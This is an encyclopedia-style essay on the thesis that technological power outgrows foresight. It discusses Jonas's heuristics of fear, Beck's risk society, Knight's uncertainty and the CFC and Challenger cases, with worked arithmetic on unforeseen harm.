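# The thesis that technological power outgrows foresight

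## Power, foresight and the gap between them

The thesis that technological power outgrows foresight holds that people in modern civilization can bring about more than they can predict, and that the unforeseen harm they cause grows with their abilities. The idea took its best-known forms in the late twentieth century. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, argued that technology had extended human action so far across space and time that predictive knowledge could no longer keep up. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck described a society increasingly occupied with risks that it has produced and cannot calculate, a position he restated in *Living in and coping with world risk society* (2011). Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organizations, argued that some systems are so complex and so tightly linked that serious accidents are eventually inevitable, however hard people work at safety.

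Power here means the range of effects an agent can bring about. An agent has more power when its effects are larger, last longer and are harder to reverse. A company that sells a refrigerant on five continents has much more power than a village that dams a stream, because the gas spreads worldwide, stays in the air for decades and cannot be recovered.

Foresight is the ability to predict the consequences that matter before acting, including unintended ones. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight divided forward-looking action into four steps, each open to error: perceiving the present situation, inferring what would happen without interference, inferring what difference the action will make, and carrying out the action as planned.

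The foresight gap is the set of consequences an agent can cause but cannot predict. It can widen even as foresight improves, if new abilities add more unpredicted consequences than better science removes. Because the gap includes consequences of actions an agent could take but doesn't, a government with a wide gap may cause little unforeseen harm if it rarely acts.

Agents in this sense include people, companies and states. They also include artificial agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out sequences of actions towards a goal. An example is a program that takes a bug report, searches the code, edits it, runs the tests and publishes the fix. A program that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Artificial agents can make mistakes at each of Knight's four steps, although he remarked in passing that machines, "generally speaking, do not make mistakes".

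### Three strengths of the thesis

The claim that power outgrows foresight may mean only that the number of unforeseen consequences grows (the count version). In the stronger share version, unforeseen consequences make up a growing proportion of all consequences, so people are getting worse at predicting the effects of what they do. In the worst-case version, the largest unforeseen harm keeps getting larger, whatever happens to the number and the share.

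A little arithmetic separates them. Let

U = N × u × h

where U is total unforeseen harm, N the number of actions, u the share of actions that turn out to have an unforeseen harm, and h the average size of that harm. (For simplicity, each action has at most one such harm, so u can stand in for the share of consequences that nobody foresaw.) Suppose a society takes 1,000 actions of some kind in a year, 5% of them go wrong in a way nobody foresaw, and each of those does 1 unit of damage. U is 50. A generation later the society takes 10,000 such actions, only 1% have an unforeseen harm, but the average harm is 20 units. U is now 2,000. Foresight per action has improved fivefold and unforeseen harm has still risen fortyfold. The count version is true of this society, since 100 unforeseen harms have replaced 50, and the share version is false.

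U rises whenever the product of N and h grows by a larger factor than u falls. In the example, the product grows by a factor of 10 × 20 = 200, while u falls by a factor of 5. If activity (N) grows by 3% a year and the average harm (h) by 2%, u has to fall by about 5% a year to keep U level, which means halving every fourteen years.

U can also fall while power grows. Suppose the society doubles its actions to 2,000, the average harm triples to 3 units, and the share of actions with an unforeseen harm drops to 0.5%. Power has grown sixfold by the first two measures, but foresight has improved tenfold, so U falls from 50 to 30. We cannot tell by logic alone which of these societies resembles the real one.

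| | Starting point | Foresight improves too slowly | Foresight keeps up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (N) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share with an unforeseen harm (u) | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average harm (h) | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Number of unforeseen harms | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Total unforeseen harm (U) | 50 | 2,000 | 30 |
| Largest single harm | 1 | at least 20 | 21 |

The bottom right figure could include one very large harm. Ten harms that average 3 units could be nine harms of 1 unit and one of 21. In that case the number, the share and the total have all improved, but the worst harm is 21 times as bad as any before it. So the worst-case version can hold where the other two fail. It can also hold with no change in what a single action can do, because more harms mean more chances of an extreme one. If harms above a given size become four times rarer each time that size doubles, twice as many unforeseen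 harms will make the typical worst one about 40% larger.

If u stays fixed, the count version follows from people doing more, so a growing number of accidents is poor evidence that foresight is failing. Supporting the share version would require comparing predictions with outcomes over time. The worst-case version depends on rare events, so there are never many cases to study. U is also least useful as a measure here, because the formula treats one harm of 20 units as equal to twenty harms of 1 unit. That is reasonable for dented cars but much less so for permanent damage.

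More power does not always mean a larger h either. Medicine, rescue services and the ability to replace a bad product with a better one are forms of power that reduce the harm from mistakes.

### Risk, uncertainty and unknown unknowns

The discussion so far assumes that u and h are known, but they seldom are. Knight distinguished ways of estimating a probability by how well a case can be grouped with others like it. We can work out that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six without throwing it. Nobody can calculate the chance of a fire in a particular house that way, but an insurer can estimate it by counting fires among similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unlike any other for past cases to help much. The manufacturer still forms an estimate, and even some confidence in it, but there is "no valid basis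 of any kind for classifying instances". Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. He granted that the difference is one of degree, since nothing is wholly unique.

John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, which began two years later, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the date at which a new invention would become obsolete. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Keynes thought that because people still have to act, they treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience warrants, and they copy one another.

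In 1937 people could worry about a European war but had no probability to assign to it. An unknown unknown is a possibility that has occurred to nobody. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, made the phrase famous at a Pentagon briefing in early 2002, which he recounts in *Known and Unknown*, but scholars had been discussing versions of the idea for decades. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect some of the names, including "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" in economics and "state space uncertainty" in philosophy. A state space is the list of everything that might turn out to be the case. Ordinary probability theory starts from a complete list and divides 100% among its entries, and new evidence then removes entries. A possibility that nobody has thought of is not on the list, so it gets no share, and the list has to grow when that possibility turns up.

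Beck's example is CFCs, a family of coolants. In 1974, about 45 years after the discovery of CFCs, the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground and cause more cancer. Beck says nobody could have known or even suspected this at the start.

A cautious chemist in 1930 might have expected *some* surprise from any long-lived gas released all over the world. *Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) formally models roughly this kind of reasoning, with a decision maker who holds a belief about how likely unknown consequences are to come to light and attaches a value to them without being able to describe them. Such an expectation would have been a reason for care, but it falls short of foresight as defined above, since it would not have led the chemist to look at the ozone layer.

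These kinds of ignorance enter U differently. An insurer does not know which houses will burn but has a fair idea of how many will, so ordinary fire losses do not count as unforeseen harm. Unknown unknowns count in full, but only once the harm is discovered. This makes the thesis awkward to test, because recent years will tend to look better than they were. An auditor of unforeseen harms in 1960 would have found none from CFCs, which had already been in use for thirty years.

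### Unforeseen and unheeded harm

Many disasters cited as failures of foresight had been predicted. On the night of January 27, 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a teleconference with NASA against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-ring seals in the boosters would fail. NASA launched anyway. The shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton et al., 2026) adds that engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings for years, and that each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

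Unheeded harm is harm that somebody predicted, but those in charge ignored the prediction or never heard about it. Unforeseen harm is harm that nobody in a position to act had predicted. The two definitions overlap when an outsider's warning never reaches the people who could use it. It makes sense to class such cases as unheeded harm, because the failure was in communicating knowledge that already existed.

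It is also easy to overestimate foresight, because a search of the archives after almost any disaster will turn up someone who worried. If one of a thousand vague warnings came true, nobody had much foresight. The Thiokol engineers' prediction was about as good as predictions get, because they named the part, the cause and the day.

The distinction between unforeseen and unheeded harm matters for the thesis because better prediction would not have prevented the *Challenger* disaster. Each case reclassified from unforeseen to unheeded weakens the claim that lack of knowledge is the main problem and makes deadlines, hierarchy and habit more likely causes. Reclassifying cases does not make power any safer, because the same arithmetic applies if u is redefined as the share of actions that cause harm despite a warning.

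### Merton and Anders

The American sociologist Robert Merton was the first to treat the subject systematically, in a short 1936 paper called "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Merton pointed out that unanticipated consequences are not necessarily undesirable. Adam Smith's merchant, for example, pursues his own profit and enriches society without intending to. The thesis about power concerns only the harmful consequences.

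Merton listed five causes of unanticipated consequences. The first is ignorance, which can be sensible, since knowledge takes time and effort that people may need for other things. The second is error, especially the habit of repeating what worked before without checking whether circumstances have changed. The third, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the intended result too badly to consider what else will follow. The fourth is basic values, which can rule out weighing consequences at all. Merton's example is the Protestant ethic, which treated hard work and thrift as duties in themselves; the wealth they produced later undermined the austerity. The fifth is the self-defeating prediction. Marx forecast growing misery among workers, and the forecast helped to inspire the labor movements that prevented some of it.

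Ignorance and some kinds of error produce unforeseen harm. The *Challenger* launch is closer to a case of immediacy of interest. Merton explained why u is never zero, but he did not argue that unanticipated consequences were multiplying, and nothing in the list is peculiar to modern technology. Barkett and colleagues trace a line of research from Merton's paper through Barry Turner, who wrote of "failures of foresight" before large disasters, to Perrow.

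The German philosopher Günther Anders claimed that the distance is *growing*. News of the Hiroshima bomb left him in a stupor, and by his own account, which Aphelis reproduces, he could not write about it until the early 1950s. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly, "the obsolescence of the human being"), Anders (1956) called the daily widening distance between people and their products *das prometheische Gefälle*, the Promethean gap. The term covers several gaps. Imagining falls behind making, as when people can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do. Feeling also falls behind doing, conscience behind knowledge, and the human body behind the machine.

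This resembles the foresight gap, except that knowledge is on the side that has run ahead. "We know more and produce greater things than we can imagine or feel," Anders wrote in *Reflections on the H Bomb*, an essay for the American magazine *Dissent*. A military planner with an accurate table of expected deaths has foresight, but may be as far as anyone from taking in what the table means. More facts would presumably not have helped the American bomber pilot Anders describes, who tried after the war to grasp what he had done, could not, and withdrew to a monastery. A year later, newspapers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it."

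Anders concluded that enormous acts are easier to commit than small ones. Horror stops most people from killing one person because they can imagine the act, but they cannot imagine killing a hundred thousand, so horror no longer stops them. Large organizations make this worse by giving each participant a small task to perform conscientiously, with no view of the whole. This is plausible as psychology, but it explains why people disregard harm better than why they fail to foresee it. Anders had no data to show that the gap widened from day to day, and he openly described his portraits of the age as exaggerations, necessary in the way that a microscope's are.

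In *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957), Anders argued that a test counts as an experiment only if its effects stay inside the laboratory. Nuclear tests failed that condition because their fallout had already contaminated Japanese fishermen, and he expected it to damage the health of people not yet born. People ordinarily learn to predict what a technology will do by trying it on a small scale and watching. With some technologies, the trial is already full-scale, so people can't learn from it without also causing the damage.

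## Hans Jonas: predictive knowledge falls behind the power to act

Hans Jonas, a student of Martin Heidegger, worked on ancient Gnosticism and then on the philosophy of biology before he turned to ethics and technology in the late 1960s, as a professor in New York. He first set out his argument about foresight in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), a talk to a congress of religion scholars in Los Angeles. The talk grew into a book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. According to *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* (Theis, 2019), the environmental movement made the book a standard work but read it selectively.

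Jonas starts with the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone*, which marvels at human cleverness but calls the earth that people plough every year "deathless" and "unwearied". In his view, people who saw nature this way had no reason to feel responsible for it. Good conduct concerned neighbors and contemporaries, and required only ordinary good sense. Nobody blamed a careful, well-meaning person for an act's distant consequences. Human power had a short reach, so it did not call for "a long arm of predictive knowledge".

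Jonas thought that modern technology had ended this situation. He did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human action now has effects that spread around the world and last for generations, even when people act for ordinary short-term reasons.
2. Many of these effects are irreversible, and together they are very large.
3. The effects accumulate, so later people act in a different world from the one in which the process began.
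4. People therefore keep meeting situations without precedent, in which past experience is no guide.
5. Predicting the effects of an action depends on experience of similar situations.
6. So predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge that gives people their power.

Jonas's conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that prediction requires similar experience, and this is only partly true. Physical laws also hold in new conditions. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by five or six degrees Celsius. This is the kind of cumulative effect Jonas had in mind, since no single coal fire makes a difference. Arrhenius had no precedent, yet his figure was within about a factor of two of modern estimates. He was much less able to predict what the warming would mean for people, and expected it to be slow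 and mostly welcome.

The contrast with the past is also less sharp than Jonas makes it. Polynesian settlers hunted the moa, the giant flightless birds of New Zealand, to extinction within a couple of centuries of arriving, and nobody can reverse that either. Jonas partly allows for such cases, because he describes how much power people in the past thought they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. Scale is a better argument for a break with the past, since the moa hunters could not have damaged the atmosphere.

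### Why prediction should lag

Jonas calls the lag a fact and says little about its cause. A plausible explanation is that making something work is much easier than foreseeing what it will do. An inventor has to predict one intended effect under largely controlled conditions, whereas foresight requires predicting every effect that matters once the invention is out in the world, where nobody controls the conditions.

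CFC coolants illustrate this well. In 1930 the American chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated one to the American Chemical Society by inhaling it and then blowing out a candle. The gas was neither poisonous nor flammable, unlike many refrigerants then in use. Midgley had checked for the dangers that matter in a kitchen, and further testing in kitchens would not have revealed the danger to the ozone layer. The chemical stability that made the gas safe indoors also allowed it to survive long enough to reach the stratosphere.

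Predicting all of a technology's important effects quickly becomes harder as their number grows. Suppose experts are right about any single effect 99% of the time. That is also the success rate for an inventor who needs only one effect. But if 100 effects matter, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If the experts improve to 99.9% but the technology reaches so much further that 1,000 effects matter, the chance is still about 37%, because it depends mainly on the number of effects multiplied by the error rate, and that product has not changed.

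People also learn to predict a technology's effects more slowly than they learn to make it work. An engineer whose pump doesn't work finds out the same afternoon and can try again, but a chemist who wrongly believes that a gas is harmless may not find out for 45 years.

This argument explains why there is a foresight gap, but not why it should grow. A farmer planting an unfamiliar crop faces the same asymmetry, because the harvest is easier to predict than the crop's other effects. The gap widens only if the effects that matter multiply faster than people get better at predicting them, which is an empirical question. People can also reduce how much they need to predict by containing a technology's effects. A chemist who keeps a reaction in a sealed vessel need not know what the product would do to the sea. The asymmetry is worst for technologies that nobody can contain, reverse or test on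 a small scale, which was Anders's complaint about nuclear tests.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that part of the future is unpredictable in principle. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover later. So nobody can predict the future course of history, at least where it depends on those discoveries.

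Nobody can predict a discovery in any detail without making it. A physicist who forecast the equations of general relativity in 1900 would have discovered the theory that year. Popper held that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results ahead of time. An outsider who already knew more might be able to predict them, but humanity as a whole has no such outsider.

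Jonas's view has some support, because the effects of a technology depend on what people later combine it with. When the laser was new in 1960, nobody could have listed all its consequences without also inventing the compact disc and the fiber-optic network.

But Popper's argument does not show that any particular harm had to come as a surprise. Predicting the damage from CFCs required new chemistry, which Rowland and Molina worked out in 1974. The argument gives no reason why someone could not have done so in 1950, if more people had been studying the upper atmosphere. The length of the lag depends partly on what a society chooses to investigate. The argument also does not show that the lag is growing, since it applied just as well in 1600. Nor is it a reason for pessimism in particular, because the inventions that will make a technology safe are as unforeseeable as those that will make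 it dangerous. Popper also allowed for many predictions about society, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

### What Jonas derives from ignorance

Jonas first derives a duty to know. People whose actions have global effects must try to find out what those effects are, and ignorance no longer excuses them. Since they cannot fully succeed, they also have a duty to admit what they do not know and to hold back because of it. Jonas calls this a new kind of humility, which comes from "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee" rather than from human weakness, as the older kind did.

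Many of the harms Jonas worried about come from millions of separate acts, so it is not obvious who bears these duties. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, addresses this problem using the work of Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher who drew on Jonas. No individual is well placed to foresee harm that arises from many people's combined actions, so Buddeberg concludes that people share a duty to look for such harms early, in public discussion that includes those who might suffer from them. This improves on Jonas's duty to know, which can otherwise seem to demand the impossible of each individual.

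Jonas then proposes a new imperative, to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He contrasts it with Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could consistently want everyone to follow. Jonas points out that someone could consistently want a splendid present followed by no future at all, though it would be wrong. The duty to keep humanity going therefore needs some other foundation. He addresses this duty mainly to governments, since private individuals rarely have the power to break it.

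In the book, Jonas grounds his ethics in metaphysics. He argues that living things have purposes, that a world with purposes is better than one without, and that the beings who can take responsibility for that world therefore ought to continue to exist. Theis considers this the most distinctive part of Jonas's ethics and also the most problematic. Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, objects that Jonas assumes a rational metaphysics is possible without managing to establish it. Jonas himself concedes, in an endnote quoted in Dinneen (2014), *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, that his basic axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible views.

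Still, a duty of this form is better placed to handle a problem raised by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit noticed that large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. People living in a ruined world in 2300 could not complain that an earlier policy had made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. This is a problem for any view on which wrongdoing needs a victim, but less of a problem for Jonas, who did not think the duty was owed to particular future people. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) pairs the two philosophers, with Jonas supplying the obligation to the future and Parfit the tools for reasoning about it.

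#### The heuristics of fear

In the passages that Dinneen quotes from the book, Jonas says we have a duty to imagine the distant effects of what we do, and a second duty to let ourselves be moved by them. He says that fear of a violent death comes naturally, but fear on behalf of people we will never meet takes practice. Anders had described the failure of imagination as a condition of the age, while Jonas treats it as something people are obliged to work on.

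He calls the method a heuristics of fear. We recognize an evil more readily than a good, so imagining a loss can show us what we value. One of his examples in *Technology and Responsibility* is a cure for aging. If nobody died, there would soon be no room for new people, and only old people who had seen everything before would be left. A reader who recoils from this has learned something about the worth of youth and of seeing the world for the first time. Readers can learn this from the scenario even if it never happens, and Jonas says it won't.

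When people decide what to do, however, it matters how likely a scenario is. Jonas saw that anyone could dismiss a distant danger as unproven, so he proposed that in uncertain cases we "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". This rule rests on a ban on gambling with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He allowed one exception, included among the extracts in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018). People may sometimes stake everything to avert the greatest evil, but never to gain the greatest good. Jonas thought the great ventures of technology did not qualify for this exception, because people undertake them to improve on what they already have.

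The rule resembles the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental law that governments may act against a serious danger before the science is certain. Dinneen says Jonas generally gets credit for the principle's theoretical foundation, although he never mentioned it by name. Guillaume sees a considerable difference between the two. Precautionary measures are provisional, and governments adjust them as the science improves. Jonas did not expect the uncertainty to go away, and in his view the possibility of the worst case could be enough reason to guard against it, whatever its probability.

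### A vaccine that nobody can recall

Suppose a new disease is about to kill 20 million people. A laboratory has developed a vaccine that spreads from person to person like a cold, and releasing it would almost certainly save all of them. But nobody could recall it afterwards, and the laboratory's scientists estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will mutate into something that kills everyone.

About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them all amounts to 8 million expected deaths. That is fewer than 20 million, so someone who wanted to minimize expected deaths among the living would release the vaccine. If we also count, say, 100 billion people who would otherwise live in the future, the expected loss rises to 108 million lives, and someone who wanted to minimize that loss would keep the vaccine in the laboratory.

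Jonas would keep it there in either case. The vaccine could do great good, but it could also end humanity, and humanity can survive without it.

Jonas's position is appealing largely because the scientists have more or less made up the figure of 1 in 1,000. The break-even point is about 1 in 400 if only living people count, and about 1 in 5,400 if future people count too. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the true probability could easily be on the other side of either point. There are no past cases to correct the estimate against, so this is uncertainty in Knight's sense, and Jonas's rule has the advantage that it works without the number.

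The drawback is that the rule gives the same answer when the probability is tiny. At one in a trillion, the expected loss among the living is less than a hundredth of one life, yet the rule would still let 20 million people die to avoid it. Jonas does not say when a danger becomes too remote to count. It is hard to believe that he would have let them die at those odds, but the rule as he states it allows this.

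### The prognosis for doing nothing

Critics of precaution also argue that doing nothing can end badly. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people become safer mainly by trial and error. He thought that requiring proof of safety before anyone may try something new amounts to demanding "trial without error", and that people who avoid all errors stop learning. They also give up the wealth that innovation would have brought, which he argued helps societies cope with disasters of every kind. Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens, to anticipation, at least where dangers are hard to predict.

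This objection starts from Jonas's own premise. If foresight is as poor as he says, we will often guard against the wrong dangers, so improving our general ability to recover may help more than additional caution.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more logical complaint in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a principle forbidding risky steps, taken strictly, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. For example, keeping a new drug off the market until the tests are finished protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Sunstein thought that precaution seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest.

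Jonas's ban concerns irreversible losses. If he had said only that the worse prognosis should prevail, he would have no good reply to the vaccine case, because withholding the vaccine would almost certainly lead to 20 million deaths. But after those deaths, the survivors could still grieve, rebuild and do better next time. Resilience and trial and error both need survivors, so neither helps against extinction. Sunstein accepted a version of this point. He proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the worst dangers when nobody can assign them probabilities, though he wanted regulators to consider the costs.

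The restriction to terminal stakes therefore answers the objection when only one of the options could be terminal, but it works less well when both could be. Suppose the disease itself has some chance of mutating and killing everyone. Releasing the vaccine would then count as averting the greatest evil, so Jonas's exception would apply, but releasing it would still be a gamble with humanity. The only sensible way to choose is to ask which danger is more likely, and Jonas's rule was supposed to work without that. Such cases are plausible. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. People may one day need this ability to survive, and a civilization that had given up rocketry as too dangerous would not have it.

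Another problem is that people who try hard enough can imagine a path to extinction from almost any choice. Withholding the vaccine might set off riots, the riots might bring down the government of a nuclear power, and so on. If people have a duty to imagine such things, and probability is not decisive, every option soon has its own prophecy of doom and Sunstein's paralysis returns. Jonas needs some test of plausibility to exclude these stories. One possible test is whether somebody can describe a mechanism and defend each step to people who know the subject. That would admit the story of a mutating vaccine and exclude most stories about riots toppling governments. It would also make his position less absolute than he intended, because judging whether a mechanism is plausible is a rough way of judging how probable it is.

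The ban also covers the *essence* of humanity, which is much vaguer than its survival and makes the ban harder to defend. Jonas worried about drugs for unruly schoolchildren, electrodes that produce contentment, and longer lives. If these count as terminal stakes, the ban no longer applies only to a few extreme cases, and Wildavsky's objection regains most of its force. A treatment for aging, for example, would prevent a great many deaths.

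Someone also has to decide which prophecy to believe. Elected governments answer to living voters, and as Jonas put it, "the non-existent has no lobby". In the book he even discussed whether a well-meaning tyranny or a noble lie might be necessary to prevent an ecological disaster. Some readers have taken this as a sign of authoritarian leanings. Dinneen argues that the passages themselves apply the heuristics of fear, by showing what may happen to people who do not restrain themselves while they still can. The remark about the lobby holds on either reading, but it explains why harm goes unheeded rather than unforeseen, since unborn people would still have no vote if every forecast were perfect.

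### A finding or an assumption

Jonas gives little evidence that foresight is falling behind the power to act. His main example is the vulnerability of nature, which was "unsuspected before it began to show itself in damage already done". This supports the claim that there was a gap between power and foresight, but does not show whether the gap was wider in 1972 than in 1872. Jonas also does not compare any predictions with outcomes.

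Jonas seems to hold two views of foresight in the book. In a passage that Dinneen quotes, he says that quantitative predictions about the environment are "at this time still uncertain", and wonders whether anyone will ever be able to compute the whole. This describes the science of the 1970s, and some of it is now out of date because forecasters have measurably improved in several fields. Elsewhere he writes that even a lengthened foresight will *necessarily* fall short of what our technology sets in motion, a claim that no measurement could overturn. It is plausible because a technology's intended effects are only some of its effects, but that was equally true of older technologies such as the plough.

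*Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the English translation in the Claremont Review of Books, sums up the position more strongly, saying that power grows exponentially while the ability to anticipate its results "tends to shrink". In the essay, Jonas says only that prediction falls behind, which can happen even if forecasting steadily improves.

Checking whether past prophecies of doom came true will not settle the question either. A prophecy of doom, Jonas says in a passage the reviewer quotes, "is made to avert its coming", and it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things turned out well. Such a prophecy is meant to work as Merton's self-defeating prediction. This is a fair defense of people whose warnings were heeded, but people whose warnings were nonsense can use it just as easily. Telling the two apart requires showing that the warning changed what people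 did and that the change prevented the harm.

The claim that foresight is losing ground, as Jonas left it, is therefore best treated as an assumption. His ban on staking humanity's existence requires only that some actions could end humanity and that people cannot reliably tell which ones. The ban would be justified even if the share of unforeseen harms were falling every year.

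## Ulrich Beck: risks that modern society produces and cannot calculate

Ulrich Beck asked what happens to a society that has begun to notice it cannot foresee the effects of its technology, whereas Jonas had asked what people in that position ought to do. Beck's book *Risikogesellschaft* came out in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident, and sold about 60,000 copies in five years, unusually many for social theory. In the English translation, *Risk Society*, Beck (1992) described the book as "projective social theory", written "without any methodological safeguards".

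In a poor society, Beck argued, politics is mainly about who gets the wealth, and people put up with smoke and foul rivers in order to have more of it. As wealth grows, people who no longer worry about getting enough food start to worry about what is in it, and the industries that made them rich produce hazards on a new scale. Political conflict then increasingly concerns who has to bear those hazards. Beck called this a risk society. He thought West Germany had started to become one by the early 1970s, though the change was far from complete.

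Beck blamed the new risks on the success of modernization. Greenhouse gas emissions, for example, rise because economies grow. In *World at Risk*, a lecture he gave in Seoul in 2008, he called these risks manufactured uncertainties, meaning that they arise as unintended side effects of technological and economic development. In his vocabulary, an earthquake is a danger because nobody's decision causes it, whereas a risk always results from a decision. The two are harder to separate than this suggests, because flood damage also depends on how many people have built on the floodplain, as the historian Uwe Lübken points out in *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011).

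Modern hazards are better distinguished from older ones by their industrial origin than by their invisibility. Beck also thought that people could see or smell older hazards, such as the filth in a medieval street, but cannot sense radiation or traces of pesticide. However, people in Victorian London could not see cholera in clear water either.

### Three features of global risk

In *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) identified three features of global risks. One is de-localization, which means that their causes and effects are not confined to one place or time. Greenhouse gases cross borders, nuclear waste stays dangerous for generations, and the chains of cause and effect in a financial crisis are too long for anyone to trace reliably.

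Incalculability means that nobody can work out a risk's consequences, because there is too little experience to go on and people disagree about what counts as harm. Beck credited Knight and Keynes with discovering this kind of uncertainty, but he added that research can create it. Researchers may find a possible danger without learning how large it is, a situation he called "science-induced not-knowing".

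Non-compensability means that money cannot make up for the loss. On this point Beck followed the French scholar François Ewald, who studied how industrial societies came to accept accidents because they could pay for them. Beck told Culver and colleagues that people in the nineteenth century often assumed a worker who hurt his arm in a factory had made a mistake. Insurance made such disputes much less bitter by treating injuries as a regular cost of production. Compensation stops working when the damage is irreversible or threatens everyone, so people turn to prevention, even of dangers that nobody has shown to exist.

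Risks often have some of the three features but not others. Global warming is completely de-localized, yet scientists can calculate a good deal about it, as Arrhenius did in 1896. A terrorist attack may be impossible to predict even if it damages only one building.

Beck thought that where all three are present, decision makers have to add imagination, suspicion and fear to what they know from experience. This resembles Jonas's heuristics of fear, but Beck was less comfortable with it. He expected overreactions to be common, because politicians suffer more for failing to act than for doing too much. One of his examples was the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its supporters justified partly as a way to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Neither supporters nor opponents of the war knew whether the danger was real, and inspectors later found no stockpiles.

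### Who is responsible, and who decides what counts

Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, defines organized irresponsibility as a system in which people and organizations jointly produce risks and avoid being held responsible for them. Beck developed the idea in a 1988 book, though the American sociologist C. Wright Mills had used the phrase in 1951 for the impersonal power of large organizations.

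Beck had already illustrated the problem with the example of contaminated soil. Chemical companies sell products that the authorities have licensed, and the authorities rely on scientific advice. Farmers say that European farm policy forces them to use a lot of fertilizer to survive. Each can blame the others, and all of them may be obeying the law.

The law can contribute to this. Suppose ten power plants each emit a tenth of the sulfur that is damaging a forest. A court may ask of each plant whether the damage would have happened without it. Each time the answer is yes, almost to the same extent, so none of the plants is liable for the damage they caused together.

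All ten managers in this example could read an accurate forecast of the damage to the forest and carry on, so organized irresponsibility explains harm that people foresee and ignore at least as well as harm that they fail to foresee. It can also make foresight worse, because people who don't expect to pay for damage have less reason to look for it.

Beck thought the power to define risks was as important in a risk society as Marx thought ownership of the factories was under capitalism. In *World at Risk*, he asks who has to show that a product is dangerous or safe, what counts as proof, who is entitled to information, and who decides on compensation. When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof may decide the outcome. A regulator who requires proof of harm before banning a chemical will then leave it on the market, while one who requires proof of safety before allowing it will keep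 it off.

In their introduction to *Risk Society*, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne describe a British case. Farm workers said that herbicides were making them ill, and the government asked an advisory committee, made up largely of toxicologists, to investigate. The committee read the laboratory studies and found no risk. When the workers returned with more medical cases, the committee dismissed them as anecdotal. After further protests, it added that the chemicals were safe if people made and used them under the correct conditions. The workers knew that these conditions were rarely met, because instructions got lost, protective clothing was inadequate, and they had to spray in the wrong weather. The committee needed this information but did not count it as evidence.

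Beck also objected to official statements that exposure to a pollutant was harmless "on average". A safe average can include people whose exposure is dangerous, just as two men have eaten one apple each on average when one of them ate both. Judging substances one at a time causes a similar problem. Someone who takes in ten pollutants, each at a fifth of its legal limit, stays within every limit, but if the effects add up, the total is twice what a regulator would allow for any one of them.

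### CFCs, from the refrigerator to the treaty

CFCs, Beck's main example of an unknown unknown, are a good test of his ideas because their story has continued for so long. By the early 1970s manufacturers were using them in spray cans and foam as well as refrigerators. The British scientist James Lovelock, who had invented a detector that could find them in minute amounts, measured them in the air over the Atlantic in 1971. In 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that CFCs posed no conceivable hazard.

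Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where the gas would end up. They worked out that it would drift up to the stratosphere intact over many years. There, ultraviolet light would split it and release chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland published this in 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. The United States and a few other countries banned CFCs in most spray cans a few years later.

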